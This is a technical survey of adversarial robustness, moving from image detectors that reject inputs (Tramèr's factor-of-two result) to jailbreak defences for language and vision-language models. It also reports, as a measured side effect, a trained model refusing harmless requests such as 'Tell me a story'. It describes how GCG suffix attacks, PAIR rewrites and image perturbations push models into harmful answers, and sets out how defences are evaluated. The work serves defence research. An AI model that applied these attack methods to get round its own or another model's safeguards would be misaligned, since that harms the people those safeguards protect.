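When an attacker also targets the detector, detection gets worse as the perturbation budget grows, just as classification does. Tramèr proved that a system allowed to reject inputs can, in principle, withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy, but no larger. Existing methods gain less, and some let an attacker force the system to reject images it would otherwise label correctly.

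### Robust accuracy with rejection

A detector f returns either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. Its robust accuracy with rejection at budget ε is

**Aᵣₑⱼ(f, ε) = share of test images x with label y for which f(x) = y, and f(x′) is y or ⊥ for every x′ within ε of x**

Suppose a detector mislabels 8 of 100 clean images and rejects another 5. An attacker then alters 30 of the remaining 87 so that the detector accepts them with a wrong label. Its robust accuracy with rejection is 57%. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero.

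### From a detector to a classifier, and back

Tramèr's theorem turns any detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is at least as accurate at ε/2. The classifier labels an image z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

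This works whenever the detector succeeds at ε on the clean image x and the altered version z is within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may return a different accepted image x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x and its label is also correct.

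The new classifier's clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it assigns the same labels to the images the detector accepted, and the clean images the detector rejected already counted as errors.

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector searches within ε/2 of its input for an image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose it accepted an altered image z with a wrong label, where z is within ε of a clean image x on which the classifier is robust. The classifier would then give the wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z and the right label to everything within ε/2 of x. This is impossible because the midpoint between x and z is in both regions.

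Building the detector from a classifier lowers clean accuracy, because the detector rejects any clean image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

### The analogy with error-detecting codes

The factor of two also appears in coding theory. Suppose a sender writes each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one flip by choosing the nearest valid message, since 100 is still nearest to the original 000, while 110 is nearer to 111.

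In Tramèr's construction, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and an altered image to a message with errors. The receiver has two valid messages to compare, but the classifier has to search a set of images for one that the detector accepts. At a search radius of 4/255, that set contains about 10²⁹³¹ images, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take nine levels. A gradient search might find an accepted image, but it isn't guaranteed to when the detector is a neural network. The construction is therefore too slow to use, but it lets us compare what detectors and classifiers can achieve.

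### What this means for accuracy curves

The two constructions together show that, with unlimited computing time, the best robust accuracy with rejection at ε equals the best robust accuracy without rejection at ε/2. The best possible accuracy still falls as perturbations grow, but with rejection the perturbation must be twice as large to cause the same drop.

Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network by Rebuffi and colleagues had 79% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 44% at 13/255. If those figures are right, detectors built from it would reach 79% at 8/255 and 44% at 26/255, so accuracy would fall by 1.9 points per extra 1/255 instead of 3.9. These would be two different detectors, because each has to search perturbations up to half the size it is built to withstand. The one built for 26/255 would correctly label only 44% of clean images.

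The gain at a given perturbation budget depends on how steeply the classifier's accuracy falls as perturbations grow. At 8/255, where this network's accuracy is about 65%, the gain is about 14 points. A classifier whose accuracy stayed flat would gain almost nothing.

Limits that hold for every classifier also apply to detectors if the attacker's budget is doubled. One example is the 19% limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classifiers with 99% clean accuracy on their artificial data. Results about the difficulty of computing a robust classifier don't transfer to detectors, because the construction is itself so slow.

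### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only the share of clean images rejected, the share of attacks missed and the clean error, so Tramèr subtracted all three from 100%. This can count the same image twice, so the true figures may be higher. The table compares some of these figures with those of the best classifiers of the time at half the perturbation budget.

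| Dataset and detector's budget | Implied accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For example, Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, this would give a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

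The more likely explanation is that the tests were too weak. Most of the papers used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and several of the detectors later failed against stronger attacks. The 81% at 20/255 came from the Mahalanobis detector, which failed in Stutz and colleagues' tests at less than half this budget.

The detector that scored 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9 was tested against adaptive attacks. But a budget that large can turn many MNIST digits into real digits of another class, which a detector should not reject.

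Robust classifiers have improved since 2022. The best trained network on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy at 8/255, so a claim of 70% with rejection at 16/255 would no longer imply a classifier more robust than any known one. The claim would still need an adaptive test, because even a weak detector can pass this check.

### Certified detectors

Certified results are a better test of the factor of two, because a weak attack can't inflate them. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a certified detector by adding a rejection class to a network. They used interval bounds to prove that every permitted change to an input leads to the correct label or to rejection. Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020.

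| Detector's ℓ∞ budget | Certified accuracy with rejection | Classifier's ℓ∞ budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The accuracies nearly match, as the theorem predicts for the best possible systems. Rejection can gain little when a curve is flat. At 8/255, for example, the certified detector's accuracy is 37%, compared with 33% for the certified classifier.

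In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) extended the method to several rejection classes. Adding classes alone can make the model degenerate, so they changed the training to make the network use all of them. They report a better balance of clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

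### Where the inference could fail

The theorem shows that the 12 claims imply an accurate but extremely slow classifier. This doesn't prove any of the claims false, because a slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it is easier, because robust accuracy seems to be limited more by data than by computation, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when labeling images, after training.

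Computing after the input arrives can help in some settings. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which a defender who does this provably beats every fixed model with the same training budget, under standard and some stronger cryptographic assumptions. Each question in the task is a point in a long calculation that has to run step by step, and a valid answer is any point far enough ahead. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions, disguised by encryption, until the questions go beyond what training covered. A defender who can still compute can answer these questions by continuing the calculation.

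This task is very different from labelling slightly altered photographs. Each question has many valid answers, and the attacker may submit any input, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply. The evidence for image classifiers is less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the defences that did extra work on each input improved on fixed ones, and all of them took longer to run.

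The theorem also needs a true distance, in which two steps can't take an input farther than their combined length. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker may change completely, doesn't have this property. Changing small patches in two different corners takes two small steps, but a single patch covering both would have to be large.

### Putting a price on rejection

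Tramèr's definition sets no penalty for rejecting an altered image. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and a fixed penalty c for a rejection, so rejecting an image lowers the expected penalty when the chance of an error is greater than c. If c is zero, the system can reject everything without penalty. With two classes and c at ½ or more, rejecting is never better than guessing, since a guess has an average penalty of no more than c. The method trains a classifier and a rejector together, against attacks on both.

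A fixed penalty counts all rejections equally, even though the system could often have labelled a slightly altered image correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and argues for rejecting the images a network would get wrong rather than every altered image.

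Chen and colleagues therefore penalize the rejection of small changes more heavily. Their example is a network trained on MNIST with confidence-calibrated training. At a budget of 0.4, its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.5%, and it rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But for 99.30% of digits, the attacks found a change of 0.02 or less that the network rejected. These were worst-case changes, so ordinary noise of that size might not cause a rejection.

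To measure this, they fix the budget ε and vary a fraction α between 0 and 1:

**Aᵣₑⱼ(f, ε, α) = share of test images that f labels correctly under every change up to αε, and labels correctly or rejects under every change up to ε**

They call the resulting plot against α the robustness curve. At α = 0 it gives Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary robust accuracy, with every rejection counted as an error. If rejecting a perturbed input adds a loss of 1 for perturbations up to size αε and 0 for larger ones, the total loss is one minus the height of the curve at α. If the loss for rejection instead falls linearly from 1 at no perturbation to 0 at size ε, the total loss is the area above the curve.

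For the calibrated MNIST network at 0.4, the loss rises from 0.245 to 0.994 if rejecting an input changed by up to 0.02 counts as an error, and to 1.000 if the limit is 0.04.

### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested a simple baseline that adversarially trains a classifier and then abstains on inputs close to its decision boundary. Chen and colleagues developed this idea into consistency-based rejection, a practical version of Tramèr's second construction:

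1. Label the input with an adversarially trained network.
2. Run PGD from the input, within a small radius ρ, to look for an image with a different label.
3. If PGD finds one, reject the input. Otherwise return the label.

Suppose ρ is 2/255 and a clean image is 6.5/255 from the boundary. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push the image across, but the system accepts the wrong label only if the altered image is more than 2/255 past the boundary, which takes a change of more than 8.5/255. The attacker can therefore only cause a rejection, which takes a change of at least 4.5/255.

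In general, an attacker needs an extra ρ of perturbation to get a wrong label accepted. If PGD finds a different label whenever one exists within ρ of the input, robust accuracy with rejection at ε is at least the network's robust accuracy without rejection at ε − ρ, provided ρ is at most ε/2. Setting ρ to ε/2 gives Tramèr's result. Chen and colleagues used much smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to avoid rejecting too many clean images.

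The table shows the loss when rejecting altered images is free. Both columns use TRADES networks, and the attacks were adapted to each method.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Rejects low confidence | Rejects inconsistent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (trained) | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| SVHN, 8/255 (trained) | 0.471 | 0.380 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (trained) | 0.500 | 0.429 |
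| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 |

The rule predicts the large gain on MNIST at 0.4. TRADES without rejection had 89.3% accuracy at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4. A rejection radius of 0.1 should move that collapse from just beyond 0.3 to just beyond 0.4, and accuracy with rejection was still 86.7% at 0.4. The same reasoning suggests that accuracy with rejection would collapse soon after 0.4, but Chen and colleagues did not test larger perturbations.

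On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls gradually as the perturbation grows, so shifting the curve by 1.4/255 helps much less. TRADES without rejection had 48.7% accuracy at 8/255 and 15.2% at 16/255, and consistency-based rejection raised these to 57.1% and 21.9%. At the usual loss of about 4 points per 1/255, we would expect the shift to add 5 to 6 points, somewhat less than the measured gains of 8.4 and 6.7. The extra gain may be real, but the attacks could only approximate the gradient through the defence's ten PGD steps, so they may have missed some errors. Rejecting low-confidence images instead gave almost no gain.

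The method rejected 9.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, many of which the network would have mislabelled. It accepted and correctly labelled about 78% of all clean images, compared with 82% labelled correctly without rejection. It also needs 22 passes through the network per image instead of one.

### Using the unlabelled test images

A defender who receives images in batches can train a new network after each batch arrives and use it to label that batch. The attacker then has to choose the perturbations before the network exists. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combined this with rejection. It trained the network to classify the labelled training images and to give each test image the same label under small changes. It then rejected any image whose label PGD could change with a perturbation of at most 2/255.

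| Defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | none |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Training on the test images, no rejection | 54.1% | none |
| Training on the test images, with rejection | 73.9% | 20.8% |

The 63.4% figure should be treated with caution because, in another test in the same study, an adversarially trained network with rejection had only 45.8% accuracy under the same kind of attack.

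The test images may also contribute less to accuracy than they appear to in the table. When Palumbo and colleagues removed them from the training loss but still trained a new network after the attack, accuracy was 72.5%, only 1.4 points lower. Most of the advantage over rejection alone may therefore come from the attacker not having the final network. The attacks simulated the defender's training, but a better simulation might find more errors.

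Their theory gives a reason to expect rejection to help at larger budgets. Suppose there are two classes and some classifier is perfect under changes of up to 12/255. With enough data, training on the test images guarantees a low error against attacks of up to 6/255, and adding rejection triples this to 18/255. The guarantee holds only if the learner finds a network that meets strict conditions around the attacked images, and such a network may not exist.

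Palumbo and colleagues note that 73.9% passes Tramèr's check because it is below the 79% that the best classifier of the time reached at 4/255. That classifier was much larger than their ResNet-20, so the check is lenient. An earlier method by Goldwasser and colleagues combines the same two ideas and has proven guarantees for simple classifiers, but it reached only 14.5% on CIFAR-10.

### When refusing is useful

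Rejecting an input works well when a person can make the decision instead. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how a medical classifier can handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to a doctor. The hard cases include images that fit more than one label and images unlike anything in the training data. Metzen and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that refers the identity check to a person when it detects a possible attack. The attacker wants the system to accept a false identity, so rejecting the input defeats the attack.

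Refusing to classify an input can also be the safest automatic response. *When Not to Classify* (2017) lists robots and financial transactions among the cases where a refusal can trigger a cautious action instead of a risky one. A refusal also gives less information to someone trying to copy a commercial classifier by submitting thousands of images and recording the labels.

But some attackers only want the system to stop working. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to set the speed. Anyone who can alter signs can make this happen repeatedly. An attacker could similarly disrupt a clinic whose doctors have time to review only a few rejected scans a day.

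Consistency-based rejection makes such attacks easier, because the attacker only has to move an image close to the decision boundary, not across it. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, TRADES without rejection kept the correct label on 89.3% of digits under attack. With rejection, that share fell to 0.4%, because the attacks could cause a refusal or an error on the rest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of images that kept their correct label under every attack fell from 48.7% to at most 45.9%.

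## Does the same decline appear in language and vision-language models?

Language models take text, which has no pixel values to change by 8/255, so researchers first have to choose another way to measure perturbation size. If they count the tokens an attacker adds, models can stay robust to perturbations much further beyond the sizes used in training than image classifiers can. Vision-language models also accept images, and their accuracy falls as image perturbations grow, much as it does in image classifiers.

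### What can stand for perturbation size in text?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. In a suffix attack, the attacker adds tokens, often a meaningless string found by computer search, to the end of a harmful request. The number of added tokens corresponds to ε.

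The other common measure is how far each token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model replaces it with before processing, is shifted. Someone with access to the embeddings can use PGD, as with images, to shift each one by up to a radius ε. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets ε relative to the average size of an embedding, so ε = 0.05 allows a shift of up to 5% of that size. Most shifted embeddings match no real token, so no user could type them.

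Neither measure limits changes in meaning the way an image norm does. A change of 8/255 usually leaves a picture of a frog recognisable, but a few added words can change the right answer completely. "Tell me how to pick a lock" becomes a different request if the user adds "in the video game I'm playing", so it makes no sense to require the same answer after every possible addition. Researchers instead start with clearly harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer.

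Counting tokens also ignores what the tokens mean. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. Replacing any token with a different one is then an ℓ2 change of √2, so replacing "big" with "large" counts the same as replacing "big" with "not".

### Training on short suffixes

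Fu and colleagues studied whether a model trained on short suffixes can withstand longer ones. They created the suffixes with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find token replacements which make the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is a guide". Each training batch had 8 attacked requests paired with refusals and 56 ordinary requests paired with normal answers.

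Their theory uses a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer. It sees N examples of inputs with d features and their outputs, and has to predict the output for a new input. The attacker adds M further examples and shifts the input of each one by a limited amount. After adversarial training with M_train added examples, the squared error under an attack with M_test examples is at most

**O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)**

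Only the last term depends on the lengths. It stays the same if M_test grows fourfold while M_train doubles, so the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the test length. This doesn't mean that training on 10 tokens protects against 100, because the bound leaves out the constants, and the first two terms remain however long the training suffixes are.

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train). They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test), using 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten responses was harmful. When they used GCG as the test attack, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 for every model.

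They also trained a larger model, Vicuna-13B, and measured GCG's success rate at each length:

| Tokens in the attack | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 53% | 6% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

The model trained on 5-token suffixes gets steadily weaker as the suffix grows, but the one trained on 20-token suffixes shows no decline even at six times that length. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier given standard adversarial training at 8/255 had 49% accuracy at that size and 16% at 16/255.

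Part of the difference comes from the units. If replacing one token counts as an ℓ2 change of √2, the total ℓ2 change grows with the square root of the number of tokens replaced, so replacing 120 tokens is only about 2.4 times as large a change as replacing 20. Image classifiers lose most of their accuracy over a range that small, so the units don't explain the whole difference. It may matter more that a suffix leaves the harmful request intact. A model that learns to judge the request and ignore the gibberish after it can do so however long the suffix is, while an image attack can alter every pixel the classifier relies on.

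The attack may also become less effective at longer lengths. GCG ran for 500 rounds at every length, although a longer suffix has far more possible combinations to search. Against Llama 3 trained on 30 tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 11% with 5 added tokens to 1% with 120. An attacker with 120 tokens should be able to do about as well as one with 5 by adding harmless filler, so GCG probably missed suffixes that would have worked, and the flat results overstate robustness to some extent.

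The relation with suffix length was also weaker for attacks that the models had not trained on. For Llama 3, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, two other suffix attacks. It was also weak for two attacks that adversarial training had nearly stopped, because their success rates varied little. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, still succeeded on 42% to 55% of requests against the 7-billion-weight Vicuna, and longer training suffixes did not clearly reduce its success. Training on short suffixes therefore protects against longer suffixes much better than against rewritten requests.

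Training is also faster with short suffixes, taking 12 to 14 hours with 20 tokens and 18 to 20 hours with 50. The trained models lost some usefulness, but a judging model still rated their answers about as good as or better than those of Davinci003, an older language model.

### What a larger embedding radius costs

Searching for text suffixes is slow because tokens can't change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that one attack in embedding space takes about 1/128 of the computation of one in an earlier GCG-based method. Their training method uses ten PGD steps to find embedding shifts that make a particular harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite those shifts, and includes ordinary conversations to help preserve the model's usefulness.

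Adversarial training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain why using a linear transformer like the one above. They derive an upper bound on the model's error under attack, and this bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. The bound covers only robustness, so it doesn't set a limit on how far a developer should raise the radius.

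Training a language model against larger perturbations makes it less useful, which limits how large the perturbations can be. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a small language model, with perturbation radii between 0.00125 and 0.3 and different settings for how closely the model had to stay to its original behaviour. Larger radii gave more robustness but lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At one extreme, the model was highly robust but had no useful ability left.

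The decline also varies between models. Fu and Wang trained six models at a radius of 0.05. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which a judging model rated the trained model's answer higher than one from Davinci003.

| Model | GCG success, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% / 12.6% | 76.9% / 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% / 7.4% | 91.0% / 15.8% |
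| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% / 23.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% / 3.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% / 20.6% | 91.1% / 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% / 18.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% |

Mistral's win rate fell by 75 points and Qwen's by 14, so a radius that one model tolerates can be far too large for another. Fu and Wang tried to reduce the damage by making the embedding matrix stretch different directions more equally. This raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 29.7%. They also gave the adversarial part of the loss a smaller weight (0.1 instead of 0.5), which could explain some of Vicuna's improvement.

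Adversarial training that perturbs a model's inner layers instead of its embeddings can reduce its usefulness just as much. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that this kind of training protected well against attacks but left Llama 2 with very poor scores on tests of usefulness.

Standard tests can miss the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained on GCG suffixes refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?". It had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. Many knowledge tests didn't reveal this because they leave out chat formatting, and the refusals appeared mainly in chat.

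### Robust image encoders

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Many of them use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions that represents both as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify images without further training by choosing the class whose description has the vector closest to the image's.

Two methods make its image encoder robust. TeCoA applies standard adversarial training to ImageNet with class names as labels. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder φ to represent an attacked image z as the original encoder φ₀ represented the clean image x:

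**minimise over φ: Eₓ [ maximum over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]**

Because the representations stay similar, developers can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. The extra training takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on 13 image datasets that neither method trained on, with two attacks from AutoAttack.

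| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 loses 24 points of accuracy between clean images and perturbations of 2/255, and another 23 between 2/255 and 4/255. As on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls steadily, with no sudden drop at the training budget. Training at 4/255 makes the decline more gradual but lowers clean accuracy by 6 points.

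Better training signals have added little so far. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined FARE's objective with one that keeps attacked images close to their captions. On 11 image collections, accuracy was 57.4% on clean images, 38.9% with perturbations of 2/255 and 23.0% at 4/255. FARE, retrained on the same images, reached 58.3%, 37.7% and 21.6%.

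The decline also appears when the encoder is part of a larger model. With the encoder from Wang and colleagues, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, correctly answered 47.5% of questions about clean images, 30.1% with perturbations of 2/255 and 24.5% with perturbations of 4/255. With the original CLIP encoder, it correctly answered 55.3%, 2.5% and 0.4%.

Larger budgets do less damage when the attacker needs a specific result. Schlarmann and colleagues altered an image to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA complied with 13 requests when the image was unaltered, 15 at 16/255, 16 at 32/255 and 23 at 64/255. With the original encoder, the corresponding counts were 12, 24, 28 and 36. Making a model comply is harder than causing any wrong label, which may be why the robust encoder helps at several times its training budget. They caution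 that better attacks might succeed more often.

Some defences adjust the model or its input as each image arrives. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports 59.8% average accuracy at 16/255 for one such defence, against 13.3% for the next best method and at most 0.13% for three adversarially trained encoders. The test used only ten steps of PGD, though, and longer attacks have sharply lowered the measured robustness of some other vision encoders.

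### Does more thinking at test time help?

Language models often give better answers if they reason at length first, and longer reasoning also makes many text jailbreaks less successful. Attacks on images have been harder to stop this way. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Zaremba and colleagues in which the share of attacked images that fooled a reasoning model fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions.

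One comparison used three versions of LLaVA. The first has the original CLIP encoder, and the second has a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. The third, Delta2, was adversarially trained at 8/255 in two stages, first when its encoder learned from web images and again when the whole model learned to follow instructions. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which introduced Delta2, reports that the second stage made the model collapse if it started from an ordinary encoder. Similarly, adversarial training on MNIST at large perturbation budgets worked only when it started from a robust network.

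In one experiment, a model had to name the shape of a football in a photograph, and PGD altered the photograph to make it answer "Cube". The prompt also included an instruction to trust the text over the image if they conflicted, followed by a statement that the ball was round, repeated up to five times. Each repetition gives the model more text to process, which is a crude way of adding computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 similar tests of shape, colour and texture.

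| Model | 16/255, no statement | 16/255, five statements | 64/255, no statement | 64/255, five statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The repeated statements help the FARE model noticeably at 16/255 but much less at 64/255, where only Delta2 gains a lot. In both the FARE case at 16/255 and the Delta2 case at 64/255, the attack is eight times the size used in training. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the benefit depends on how far the attack exceeds what the model has learned to handle.

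The table measures attack effort, and an attacker can usually run more than 63 steps. Extra computation delayed these attacks, but that doesn't show the images were safe. At 64/255, successful attacks on Delta2 also made the ball look like a cube, so "Cube" was no longer clearly a wrong answer.

McDonald and colleagues also used 200 images that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool substitute models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these images from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the original LLaVA. The last gain did not meet their strict threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that models without robust training can benefit a little. Model size alone didn't help much, as step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 90 billion weights only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

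A model trained specifically for long reasoning gained significantly from thousands of extra reasoning tokens only after its encoder was trained with FARE. Given a picture of a weevil, the robust version mentioned the insect's snout 28 times while reasoning. The ordinary version mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

At smaller perturbation budgets, extra computation can help more as the attack grows. *TAME* (2026) adapts CLIP's prompts to each test image. Taking four adaptation steps instead of one raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.1% at 1/255, from 40.6% to 45.1% at 2/255 and from 18.3% to 28.8% at 4/255. Accuracy still fell as perturbations grew, but more slowly with four steps than with one.

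### Screening requests and answers

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and add a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. The judge in Fu and colleagues' experiments, a language model trained to recognise harmful responses, could serve as this classifier if it checked each answer before the user saw it.

A classifier that screens a model's answers has an easier task than a detector of altered images, because it only has to recognise harmful content, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input. Bomb-making instructions are equally harmful whether the suffix that produced them had 5 tokens or 120, so the screen doesn't have to get worse as the suffix grows. However, a longer suffix gives the attacker more room to ask for a disguised answer, such as one in code. We can't use Tramèr's link between detection and classification to work out how much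 a screen can gain, because the link requires a true distance and the number of appended tokens isn't one.

Combining a screen with a robust model can help a lot if they fail on different requests. If an attack gets a harmful answer 7% of the time and the screen misses 5% of harmful answers, 0.35% of attacks get through when the failures are independent. An attacker who targets both can make the failures coincide, so that as many as 5% could get through. Attacks adapted to their target have succeeded nearly every time against some widely used language models, so it isn't safe to assume the failures are independent.

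Screening also blocks some harmless requests from ordinary users. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the screen blocks 1% of the others, it stops about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.
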